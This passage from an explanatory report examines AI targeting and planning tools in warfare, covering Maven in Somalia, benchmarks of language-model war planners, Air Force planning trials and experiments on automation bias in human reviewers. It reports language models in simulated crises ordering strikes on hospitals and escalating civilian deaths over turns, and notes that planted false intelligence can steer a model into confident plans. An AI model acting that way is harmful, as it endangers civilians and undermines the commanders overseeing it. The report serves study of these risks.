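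By the usual measures of accuracy, the software succeeded, because it detected a vehicle that was there. If Barakat's account is right, the error came afterwards, when someone mistook a vehicle near a raid for a hostile one. But without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. When a detector finds more objects, people have more chances to misidentify one, and during a raid they may have only seconds to judge what it is. Public sources do not show how the software labelled the vehicle, what score it gave or what the commander heard.

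### Strikes in Somalia

According to Manson, Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Developers had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased with the introduction of AI targeting and that there is no evidence it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

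The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can't separate the strikes that used it from those that didn't. They have to compare the periods before and after it arrived.

Such a comparison needs a record of strikes and the harm they did, and Airwars keeps the fullest one. *Back Again* (2023), a study of the Somali campaign, lists its sources, including Somali and American news reports, military statements, official replies to information requests and posts on Somali social media. The study left out claims Airwars considered unsubstantiated and counted 329 likely US strikes. US Africa Command had acknowledged 245 of them, so about a quarter have no official confirmation.

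Deaths are harder to count than strikes. Sources often disagree, so Airwars records a minimum and a maximum for each event. It also grades the evidence, rating a claim "fair" if at least two credible sources support it. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* describes an earlier release with 61 events since 2007 in which American action had allegedly harmed civilians. Only 31 of them had been confirmed by Africa Command or rated "fair" by Airwars. Including the weaker claims nearly doubles the number of events, and changes in the quality of reporting over time could also affect the apparent trend.

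Official casualty figures are not a good substitute. Africa Command's internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019, according to The Intercept (2020), but the command acknowledged none for the whole year.

Even with perfect counts, looser strike rules would be another plausible explanation for a rise after December 2017. In March 2017, President Trump declared Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty explains in Democracy Now!'s *The Hidden US Air War* that US forces had previously needed near-certainty before a strike, but now followed the looser rules for war zones such as Afghanistan. He thought this had made a huge difference to civilian casualties.

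At least one case fits his explanation and can't be due to Maven's arrival in Somalia, which came in December 2017. On 12 November, a strike killed three men who had lain down to sleep under a tree after irrigating farmland late into the night. *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (The Intercept, 2019) reports that Amnesty gathered consistent testimony from 18 people and argued that the broader mandate had created the conditions for such incidents.

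The choice of baseline can therefore decide the result. The invented figures below show how.

| Period | Strikes | Strikes that harmed civilians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year under the old rules | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| Nine months under the new rules, before Maven | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| A year under the new rules, with Maven | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Strikes that harmed civilians rose fivefold after Maven came into use, compared with the period under the old rules, but the share of strikes that harmed civilians was the same as in the nine months just before Maven. Those nine months are the fairer baseline, though the period is short and the numbers are small. If five harmful strikes a year were normal, chance alone would produce eight or more in about 13% of years.

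Maven's arrival date is also weak evidence of when it was used. Analysts in Somalia soon gave up on the first version, so some of the strikes after December 2017 probably did not involve Maven. The new rules may have made the software's extra detections more dangerous, because commanders needed less certainty to act on them. If so, the harm cannot be cleanly divided between the rules and Maven.

Shabibi's claim that nobody has shown a reduction in harm is much easier to defend than the suggestion that Maven caused an increase. It also matters because supporters of these systems often promise greater precision, which they would need the same missing comparison to prove.

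### What the missing records would add

Journalists and monitoring groups can often establish that a strike killed civilians, which weapon was used, and what the site looked like from above. They can rarely show that the targeting software made an error, because they would need to know both what it produced at the time and what the target actually was. To show that the error caused the deaths, they would also need to know what the people involved would have done without the software.

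Official inquiries don't necessarily fill this gap. A Pentagon investigation of a 2018 strike in Somalia acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that personnel had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). If the procedures let staff act on a weak identification, such a finding can be accurate even though the cause of the deaths remains.

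Fairly ordinary data would help investigators. For Minab, they would need the date when someone last verified the entry, what Maven displayed about its age, and which images reviewers opened. For Lavender, they would need each person's score, that day's threshold, and how long an officer spent on the name. Investigators of the USS Vincennes shootdown had tapes that served the same purpose.

Machine learning makes targeting recommendations harder to check. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission in September that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether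 anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Such an audit would require a log of more than the final recommendation.

Logs alone would not provide a comparison group either. An army could create one without taking the software away from troops in combat. It could give recorded footage from past operations to two groups of analysts, let only one group use the software, and count each group's mistakes. This test would lack the fear and urgency of a real operation, but it would measure the software's effect more directly than comparing deaths before and after 2017.

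Public records also start from incidents of harm, so if software correctly warns a commander that a building is a school and he cancels the strike, Airwars has nothing to record. One confirmed mistake disproves a claim that the system makes none, but it doesn't show whether mistakes are more or less common than they were with spreadsheets.

Outsiders sometimes can't examine the software's role in a strike because it is disputed who carried the strike out. The UN mission found that a second American strike on 28 February hit a sports centre in the town of Lamerd and killed or injured 22 civilians. Central Command says it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day.

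## Language models and learned planners that propose courses of action

The software in those strikes helped staff find or list targets. Newer tools also draft a course of action, a plan for which units will do what, where, when and with which weapons. Some are language models that write the plan as text. Others are planners trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator to choose moves from a set list.

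### How a language model writes a plan

A language model predicts how a text continues. The text it starts from, called the prompt, might contain the commander's intent, a list of units, intelligence reports and a table of weapons. The model scores every fragment of text in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in an image classifier. The software picks one fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole plan is a product of these steps:

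P(plan) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are successive fragments.

Suppose a language model is drafting a plan for a brigade to cross a river. After "the tanks cross at the northern", it might give "bridge" a probability of 0.8 and "ford" 0.2. These numbers measure how well each word continues the text, not whether the bridge can carry a tank. Once the model picks "bridge", it schedules the fuel trucks, artillery and reserve around a bridge crossing. If the bridge can bear only 20 tonnes, the tanks can't use it and the plan fails, even though it is fluent and consistent.

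A plan is harder to check than a classifier's label, which a reviewer can compare with the image. A plan depends on many claims, and a false one may be unstated, such as the assumption that a bridge is strong enough to cross. If a plan depends on 30 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is a 26% chance that at least one is false.

Changing one detail of a prompt can also change the plan. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran the same simulated crisis in three regions, with nothing else changed. Google's Gemini-2.5 ordered about 1.8 times as many strikes on dual-use sites, such as bridges and power stations, when the crisis was set in the Middle East as when it was set in the South China Sea. Of the other two models, one showed a smaller regional difference and the other showed no statistically significant difference. Because changing the region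 changes more than the wording, the experiment doesn't measure how a model responds to two versions of the same order.

Language models are also harder to test than classifiers. Testers can count how often a classifier confuses one label with another, but a language model has no fixed list of outputs. If it had just two reasonable choices at each of 500 steps, there would be more than 10^150 possible plans. Testers can sample only a few of them, and they have to decide what makes a plan good.

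### WARBENCH

For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), from universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. Nine models each wrote a course of action for every scenario. A plan could earn up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. The total, divided by ten, gives a decision-quality score between 0 and 1.

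The team then deleted sentences from the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences deleted, 0.74 with 40% deleted and 0.52 with 60% deleted. Contradictory intelligence lowered its score more. When false, conflicting reports from apparently credible sources replaced 40% of the facts, the model scored 0.48, a drop of 0.36, compared with a drop of 0.10 when the same amount of information was missing.

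When a scenario no longer mentioned terrain or civilians but still gave troop numbers, models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. They did not routinely ask for clarification or become more cautious. An enemy who planted a false report might therefore lead a model to produce a confident plan based on it, without poisoning any training data.

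However, no human planners took the test, and some of the drop in scores was unavoidable because nobody can choose a target whose description is missing. As with tanks in snow, the scores do not separate the model's brittleness from the difficulty of the task.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Three of the nine language models being tested graded the plans, using checklists from experts in military law. Li and colleagues compared these models' judgments with those of human experts on 27 scenarios and found 85% to 93% agreement, but the comparison covered breaches of the law, not tactical quality. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, although OpenAI did not release one of the models, GPT-5.4 Pro, until March. Newer models have since superseded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro and may handle conflicting reports differently.

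Even a reliable score would leave out much of what a commander does. A plan that earned full marks for targets, forces and timing but disregarded the survival of friendly troops would score 0.8, close to the best model's average. The scoring also gives no credit for gathering more information. A commander with two conflicting reports about a bridge would probably send someone to check, but the model has to submit a finished plan. The scenario ends there, so the enemy never reacts, no orders are lost and the model never has to abandon a failing plan.

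### Legal risk and escalation in simulated crises

WARBENCH also measured how often models' responses complied with the law of armed conflict in scenarios where it was at issue. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31% of the time, and only 7.5% after the team compressed it to save memory. An army that expects to lose its data links might want a model that runs on local hardware, but these models had the lowest compliance rates. Having models reason at length before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

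Drinkall studied how language models behave over a series of decisions. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries in a 14-turn air war. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which included five kinds of strike on military targets, five on dual-use sites and five on civilian ones, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 simulations.

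| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 |

These models usually avoided civilian targets. Six countries taking three actions a turn would make 252 choices in a simulation, and random choices would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets. An adviser that sometimes proposes bombing a hospital still needs close supervision, though a reviewer would notice a hospital on the list. Every model also ordered about 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per simulation. These are harder to review because their legality depends on weighing the expected civilian harm against the military gain.

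Drinkall adapted the set-up from a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises and scored how far their actions escalated the conflict. Drinkall measured escalation by estimated civilian deaths, based on past attacks on similar targets. The average estimate per strike on a dual-use or civilian target rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This may be partly because each prompt summarised the previous turns, so after a few violent turns the most natural continuation was more violence.

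People escalate wars too, and the study had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have done better. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes. All three models now have newer versions, so the figures are an outdated guide to which company's model is safest. They are better evidence that models can differ widely in the same crisis, and that testing single decisions may miss behaviour that develops over several turns.

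### Planners that learn by trial and error

A planner trained by reinforcement learning takes numbers that describe the situation as input and chooses actions from a fixed set, rather than writing text. In training, it tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward after each one, and gradually becomes more likely to choose those that lead to a higher total reward.

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, trained such planners, which they call coordinators, to direct aircraft against wildfires. The task is civilian, but like a military headquarters, the coordinator directs several types of aircraft while the situation changes. Every ten simulated minutes, it reads the weather, the fire's shape and the positions of ten aircraft, and assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics. There are about two trillion possible combinations at each step, so testers know the full set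 of possible outputs but can't try them all.

The mission score is:

score = 1 − ¼ × (burnt area + cost + emissions + deaths) − escape

Each item in brackets is a share of the worst possible result for the area, and "escape" is 1 if the fire crosses the edge of the map and 0 otherwise. The reward at each step is the change in this score. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far each update can move the coordinator's choices by maximising the average of

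min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A]

Here ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is how much better the action turned out than expected. If an action with a 10% probability turns out better than expected, raising its probability to 12% increases the training objective, but raising it further adds nothing. A few lucky fires therefore cannot greatly change the coordinator's behaviour.

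A coordinator optimizes the score exactly as its designers wrote it. In this formula, the death of every resident lowers the score by 0.25, while a fire that leaves the map lowers it by 1. The researchers call their measure notional, but a military planner would need a similar formula to weigh friendly losses against civilian deaths and captured ground. An officer who saw only the resulting orders might never notice that the weights were badly chosen.

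The researchers trained one coordinator on a forgiving scenario, modelled on the January 2025 Palisades fire in California, and another on a much harder one in the Pyrenees. A third trained on both, with the same total number of practice fires. The table shows average scores over 1,000 test fires in each place, including the Greek island of Salamis, where none of them had trained.

| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
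|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained on Palisades contained 98% of the fires there but did worse than random tactics on Salamis. Its high score on Palisades did not predict this failure. Almost any tactics work in Palisades, so training there probably rewarded good tactics little more than bad ones.

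Training on both scenarios gave the best average everywhere, but across the two training scenarios it beat training on the Pyrenees alone by only 0.495 to 0.480. The paper reports one training run for each coordinator, so chance differences in training could explain a gap that small. The order of training also mattered. A coordinator that trained on Palisades for the first half and the Pyrenees for the second averaged only 0.467, perhaps because it forgot some of what it had learned first.

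In another test, the researchers changed only one training condition, starting every fire at the same point. The resulting Pyrenees coordinator scored 0.927 on that fire but −0.069 when the starting point varied. Most of that drop occurred because the varied fires were harder, as even the best coordinator scored only 0.018 on them. Gain over random tactics is a fairer measure, and it was about 60% lower for the coordinator trained on a single fire than for the one trained on varied fires (0.053 versus 0.139).

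Real command would probably be more difficult for such planners. Çetinkaya and colleagues assume that the coordinator has perfect information and that every aircraft carries out its orders. The coordinator is also fighting a fire rather than an enemy who would study its habits.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most direct public comparison of machine and human plans comes from the US Air Force. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) give software teams about two weeks to build planning tools, then test the tools on the same problems that military crews are given.

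In the second round, in 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon for each target. Crews produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that not all the machine plans were viable and that their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both descriptions could be true if the human plans also contained many errors.

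The third round, in September 2025, supports that possibility. Its problems were harder, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Crews took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool reached 97% and that the software needed less than a minute.

The comparison that produced the 97% and 48% figures favoured the software in several ways. The 97% is the score of the best of the tools from seven teams, while the 48% describes human performance in general. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress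 and gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material to learn. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could read it. In a real crisis, someone would have to do that work while the situation changed.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. The published accounts do not explain how it judged them or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused errors in the second round, and staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts) but that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

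Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force again saw faster decisions in a May 2026 experiment that combined several tools, although it was still analyzing the results. In July, a Space Force officer led a joint crew in another experiment. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* focuses on that crew's workload and on a quicker way to buy software, so it adds little evidence about whether the plans were good.

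General Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a human would have to check whether the plans were viable. The number of plans makes that difficult. In the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 would be faulty.

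## What experiments show about human oversight

General Claude concluded that a human must check machine-made plans, which assumes that the human can tell which ones are faulty. The published DASH figures compare plans written by crews with plans written by software, so they don't show how many of the 90 faulty plans in a batch of 300 a crew would catch. Researchers have come closer to measuring this in other experiments by giving people wrong advice from a supposed machine and counting how often they follow it.

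### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

An officer who has to approve or refuse a strike needs enough time to check whether the software has mislabelled, say, a farm lorry as a hostile missile launcher. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision* (2010) tested the idea that people rely on automation to cope with a heavier workload. People planning missile strikes used the software significantly more often under time pressure, although their overall strategy did not change significantly.

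The officer needs evidence the software didn't use, such as a report from someone near the road. She also has to be good at the task itself, here telling a launcher from a lorry, and know the conditions in which the software tends to fail.

An officer overseeing a decision-support system also needs the authority to refuse its advice. If her commander expects a thousand decisions an hour, she may formally have that authority and still be penalized for using it. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) warns that these systems are especially prone to ethical problems over automation and accountability. Participants in the experiments below could refuse the advice freely, with no superior officer waiting for an answer.

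Finally, the operator needs some sign that a case deserves a closer look, because she can't investigate every one. This could be a warning that the image is unlike the training data, or a disagreement between two sources. According to Larwood and colleagues, the advice itself can hinder the operator if it keeps changing, makes no sense to her, or takes too long to understand. An operator who repeatedly gets such advice may start to ignore all of it, or accept it without understanding it.

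Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Oliverio. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving the strike on the lorry. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, for example by overlooking a real launcher that the detector missed. Most of the experiments here measure only errors of commission.

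Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it is better than one's own judgement. It can also lead to deaths, for example if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school. The analysts in Somalia who gave up on Maven's first algorithms may have been sensible to ignore them, because the algorithms were performing badly, so their case is not a clear example of algorithm aversion.

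The Vincennes shootdown is a doubtful example too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected its output. But according to the Pentagon's investigation, the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves, so they ignored correct data rather than rejecting a correct recommendation.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

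*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features partly or fully hidden.

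In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change or keep the answer. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also varied whether the recommendation was right.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after its advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% towards the middle and 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand.

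The top end of that curve is uncertain. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. The 16% therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted to everyone else.

It is also unclear how much of the switching was a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone at that level has good reason to take advice from a system described as well tested. Participants who got every practice round right switched less often after AI advice, 18% of the time compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as well tested mattered less than skill, raising switching by under two percentage points on average.

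### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to work out the answer.

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views and knowledge of AI. The intervals do not overlap. Cadets also responded more to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the public switched at almost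 the same rate in both cases.

This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training was responsible. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against 52% for the public. They also took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people, and all attended one American academy, West Point, while the public sample came from nine countries. The statistical adjustment covers some of these differences but cannot separate the effect of training from the traits of people who apply to West Point.

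The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Those figures are hard to accept as a measure of algorithm aversion because the paper's count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its count is 516, almost as many as all the rounds with AI advice. There would have been about 524 of those, since 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and four ninths of these rounds came with AI advice.

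The cadets' accuracy also suggests that some of the 229 supposed rejections of correct advice were not real, because keeping an answer that matches the AI's advice is not a rejection. If half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, the 229 would be 89% of those rounds. Cadets would have had to be wrong at first in at least 89% of them for every rejection to be real, but they were right 77% of the time in practice. The study is therefore better evidence about bad advice than about good advice.

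### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the task harder to check. Participants saw eight grey images of places, one at a time for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

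The first experiment tested 135 people from a university sample, who saw either a life-sized humanoid robot or its image on a screen. The second tested 423 online participants. The researchers showed participants the suffering that mistakes could cause, including the deaths of children, so that they would take the task seriously.

| Result | University | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
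| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identifications that were right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications kept after it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The reversal rates are far higher than the switching rates in the aircraft experiments, but the percentages aren't directly comparable. Holbrook and colleagues count only cases in which the robot disagreed, while the aircraft researchers also count rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. People in the easier aircraft rounds could also check the advice against the picture, whereas those in the robot experiment could no longer see the symbol.

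The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of cases when an expressive humanoid disagreed and in 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, so an army can't expect a plain screen to prevent the problem. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more often. Those who reversed had also been less confident initially. In the university sample, their initial confidence was about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

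Participants would have had difficulty working out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so. It disagreed in six of the 12 trials. A robot as accurate as the university participants, with independent errors, would have disagreed with them in about 40% of trials, or roughly five of the 12. Nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not learn from mistakes either.

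Many of the reversals were reasonable given what participants knew. Troublingly, though, participants assumed the robot was competent without any evidence of its record, even though it had told them it could be wrong. A targeting officer may be in a similar position if nobody tells her which of last month's strikes hit the right vehicle. But the researchers stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating it with people who have relevant expertise. The percentages should not be used to estimate how often officers would defer to Maven.

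### When a human reviewer improves the result

Following bad advice is only one part of an officer's performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results with a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average of the team − average of the comparison) / s

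Here s is the standard deviation of the results, and J is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the team scored about 5 points higher. In the table, "the better one" means people alone or AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
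| Team against the better one | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that create content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In experiments, people usually did better with AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Whether people added anything depended heavily on whether they were better than the AI to begin with. One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI's 73% alone.

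A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, of which a share a are valid. A reviewer stops a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly blocks a share w of the valid ones. The share of correct decisions after review is

a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Human review raises the share of correct decisions only if c / w is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the share of recommendations that are valid, c is the probability that the reviewer stops a wrong strike, and w is the probability that the reviewer stops a valid one. If 95% of the recommendations are valid, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to stop a wrong strike as a valid one. If 60% are valid, the reviewer has to be more than 1.5 times as likely.

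A hypothetical reviewer stops 60% of wrong strikes and blocks 10% of valid ones. If the software recommends 1,000 strikes and 95% are valid, her review lowers the share of correct decisions from 95% to 88.5%, because she stops 30 wrong strikes but blocks 95 valid ones. If only 60% are valid, her review raises the share from 60% to 78%, because she stops 240 wrong strikes and blocks 60 valid ones.

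A brittle classifier may be more accurate than a human reviewer in summer but less accurate in snow, which is a strong reason to keep the reviewer. She can help only if she notices that conditions have changed and can still do the task well herself in the new ones. The experiments mostly compared people and AI on one set of tasks, so they don't show whether people notice such a change.

Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equal. In the 95% case, the review is still worthwhile if a mistaken strike is more than about 3.2 times (95/30) as bad as a blocked valid one. Most people would say killing a family in a farm lorry is much worse than letting one launcher escape for now. The balance is different for a ship under missile attack, where one blocked interception can kill the crew.

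The result for content-creation tasks is more hopeful for course-of-action planning, where a staff could rewrite a machine's draft instead of only accepting or rejecting it. But it rests on only 34 results, and its confidence interval includes zero. The experiments also predate current AI systems. Better AI would put more tasks in the group where human involvement lowered the score, unless designers change what they ask people to do.

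### Students, cadets and serving officers

None of these results comes from a trained crew at work. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in team performance between types of participants, who included doctors, students and paid online workers. That gives some support for applying the results to crews, but the West Point study suggests that a military sample can do better than the public.

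Experience doesn't eliminate automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses an aviation case study to argue that interfaces contribute to this bias even in highly trained pilots. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also professionals, but their training had taught them to trust the system, so the content of training matters as much as its length.

In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an assistant in a command-and-control simulation. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The study then tested the cadets' judgement with a fictional wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians, with five options. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and later recommended protecting the civilians.

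After the first recommendation, 48% of cadets changed their answer, and the rate was almost the same for the robot and the person. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation, and 16 of the 30 ended up where they had started. The choice had no correct answer, so the study measured influence rather than the ability to catch an error. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because someone asked again. Even so, advice from a familiar assistant can apparently sway a decision about civilian lives in either direction.

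Evidence from serving officers is more limited. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to find out what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented options whose features vary at random. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), he reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

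These surveys measure what officers say about trust, but an officer who is sceptical in a questionnaire may still accept a recommendation when tired and working through a long queue. To test this, researchers would have to give serving targeting staff realistic cases with known errors and count how many the staff catch.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Many designers try to help reviewers by showing why the software chose a label or how confident it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Some explanations could still work, since the average covers very different experiments, but the finding gives little reason to rely on them by default.

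Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. If software highlights a supposed gun barrel in a picture of a tractor, for example, its wrong label might look better supported. A confidence score can also stay high when the software is usually wrong, as it did with the Air Force's missile-finding program.

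A plain statement of what testers have and have not measured, such as "not tested on snow", may be more useful. The cadets responded to a description of testing, but in that experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the description did not help them. Such statements are useful only if they are true and apply to the conditions at hand.

### Deciding first, and taking longer

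If officers commit to an answer before they see the machine's, the machine can't shape their first impression. Participants in both the aircraft and the robot experiments answered first, and many still changed correct answers after seeing the machine's. Deciding first did not prevent these mistakes, and the experiments can't show whether it reduced them, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

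Deciding first also leaves a record. If an officer writes "civilian lorry" and changes it to "launcher" after seeing the screen, her commander can ask what new evidence justified the change. This takes longer, since she has to examine every case from the beginning. That may be practical for a list of fixed sites, but not for thousands of detections a day.

Forced delay is one of the measures psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, intuitive answers. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. They suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. The meal-planning result may not carry over to targeting, and a pause helps only if people can use it to check something. In the robot experiment, participants could study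 the last image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol they needed.

### A second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more errors than one, provided they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each lets through 20% of the wrong strikes. If their judgements are independent, 4% get past both, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. Where either reviewer can stop a strike, the two will also block more valid strikes than one would.

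None of the experiments here tested two reviewers, but two of them suggest that a second officer who sees "approved by Major Smith" may accept the major's judgement as readily as a machine's. In the nine-country study, a human analyst with extensive testing and training influenced people at least as much as the AI did, and about 24% switched after such advice however well they had done in practice. Tossell and colleagues' cadets followed the human assistant about as readily as the robot.

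The second reviewer should examine the case before seeing the first reviewer's answer, and preferably have different information. Two officers who study the same blurred image from the same drone are likely to misread it the same way.

### Training on machine failures

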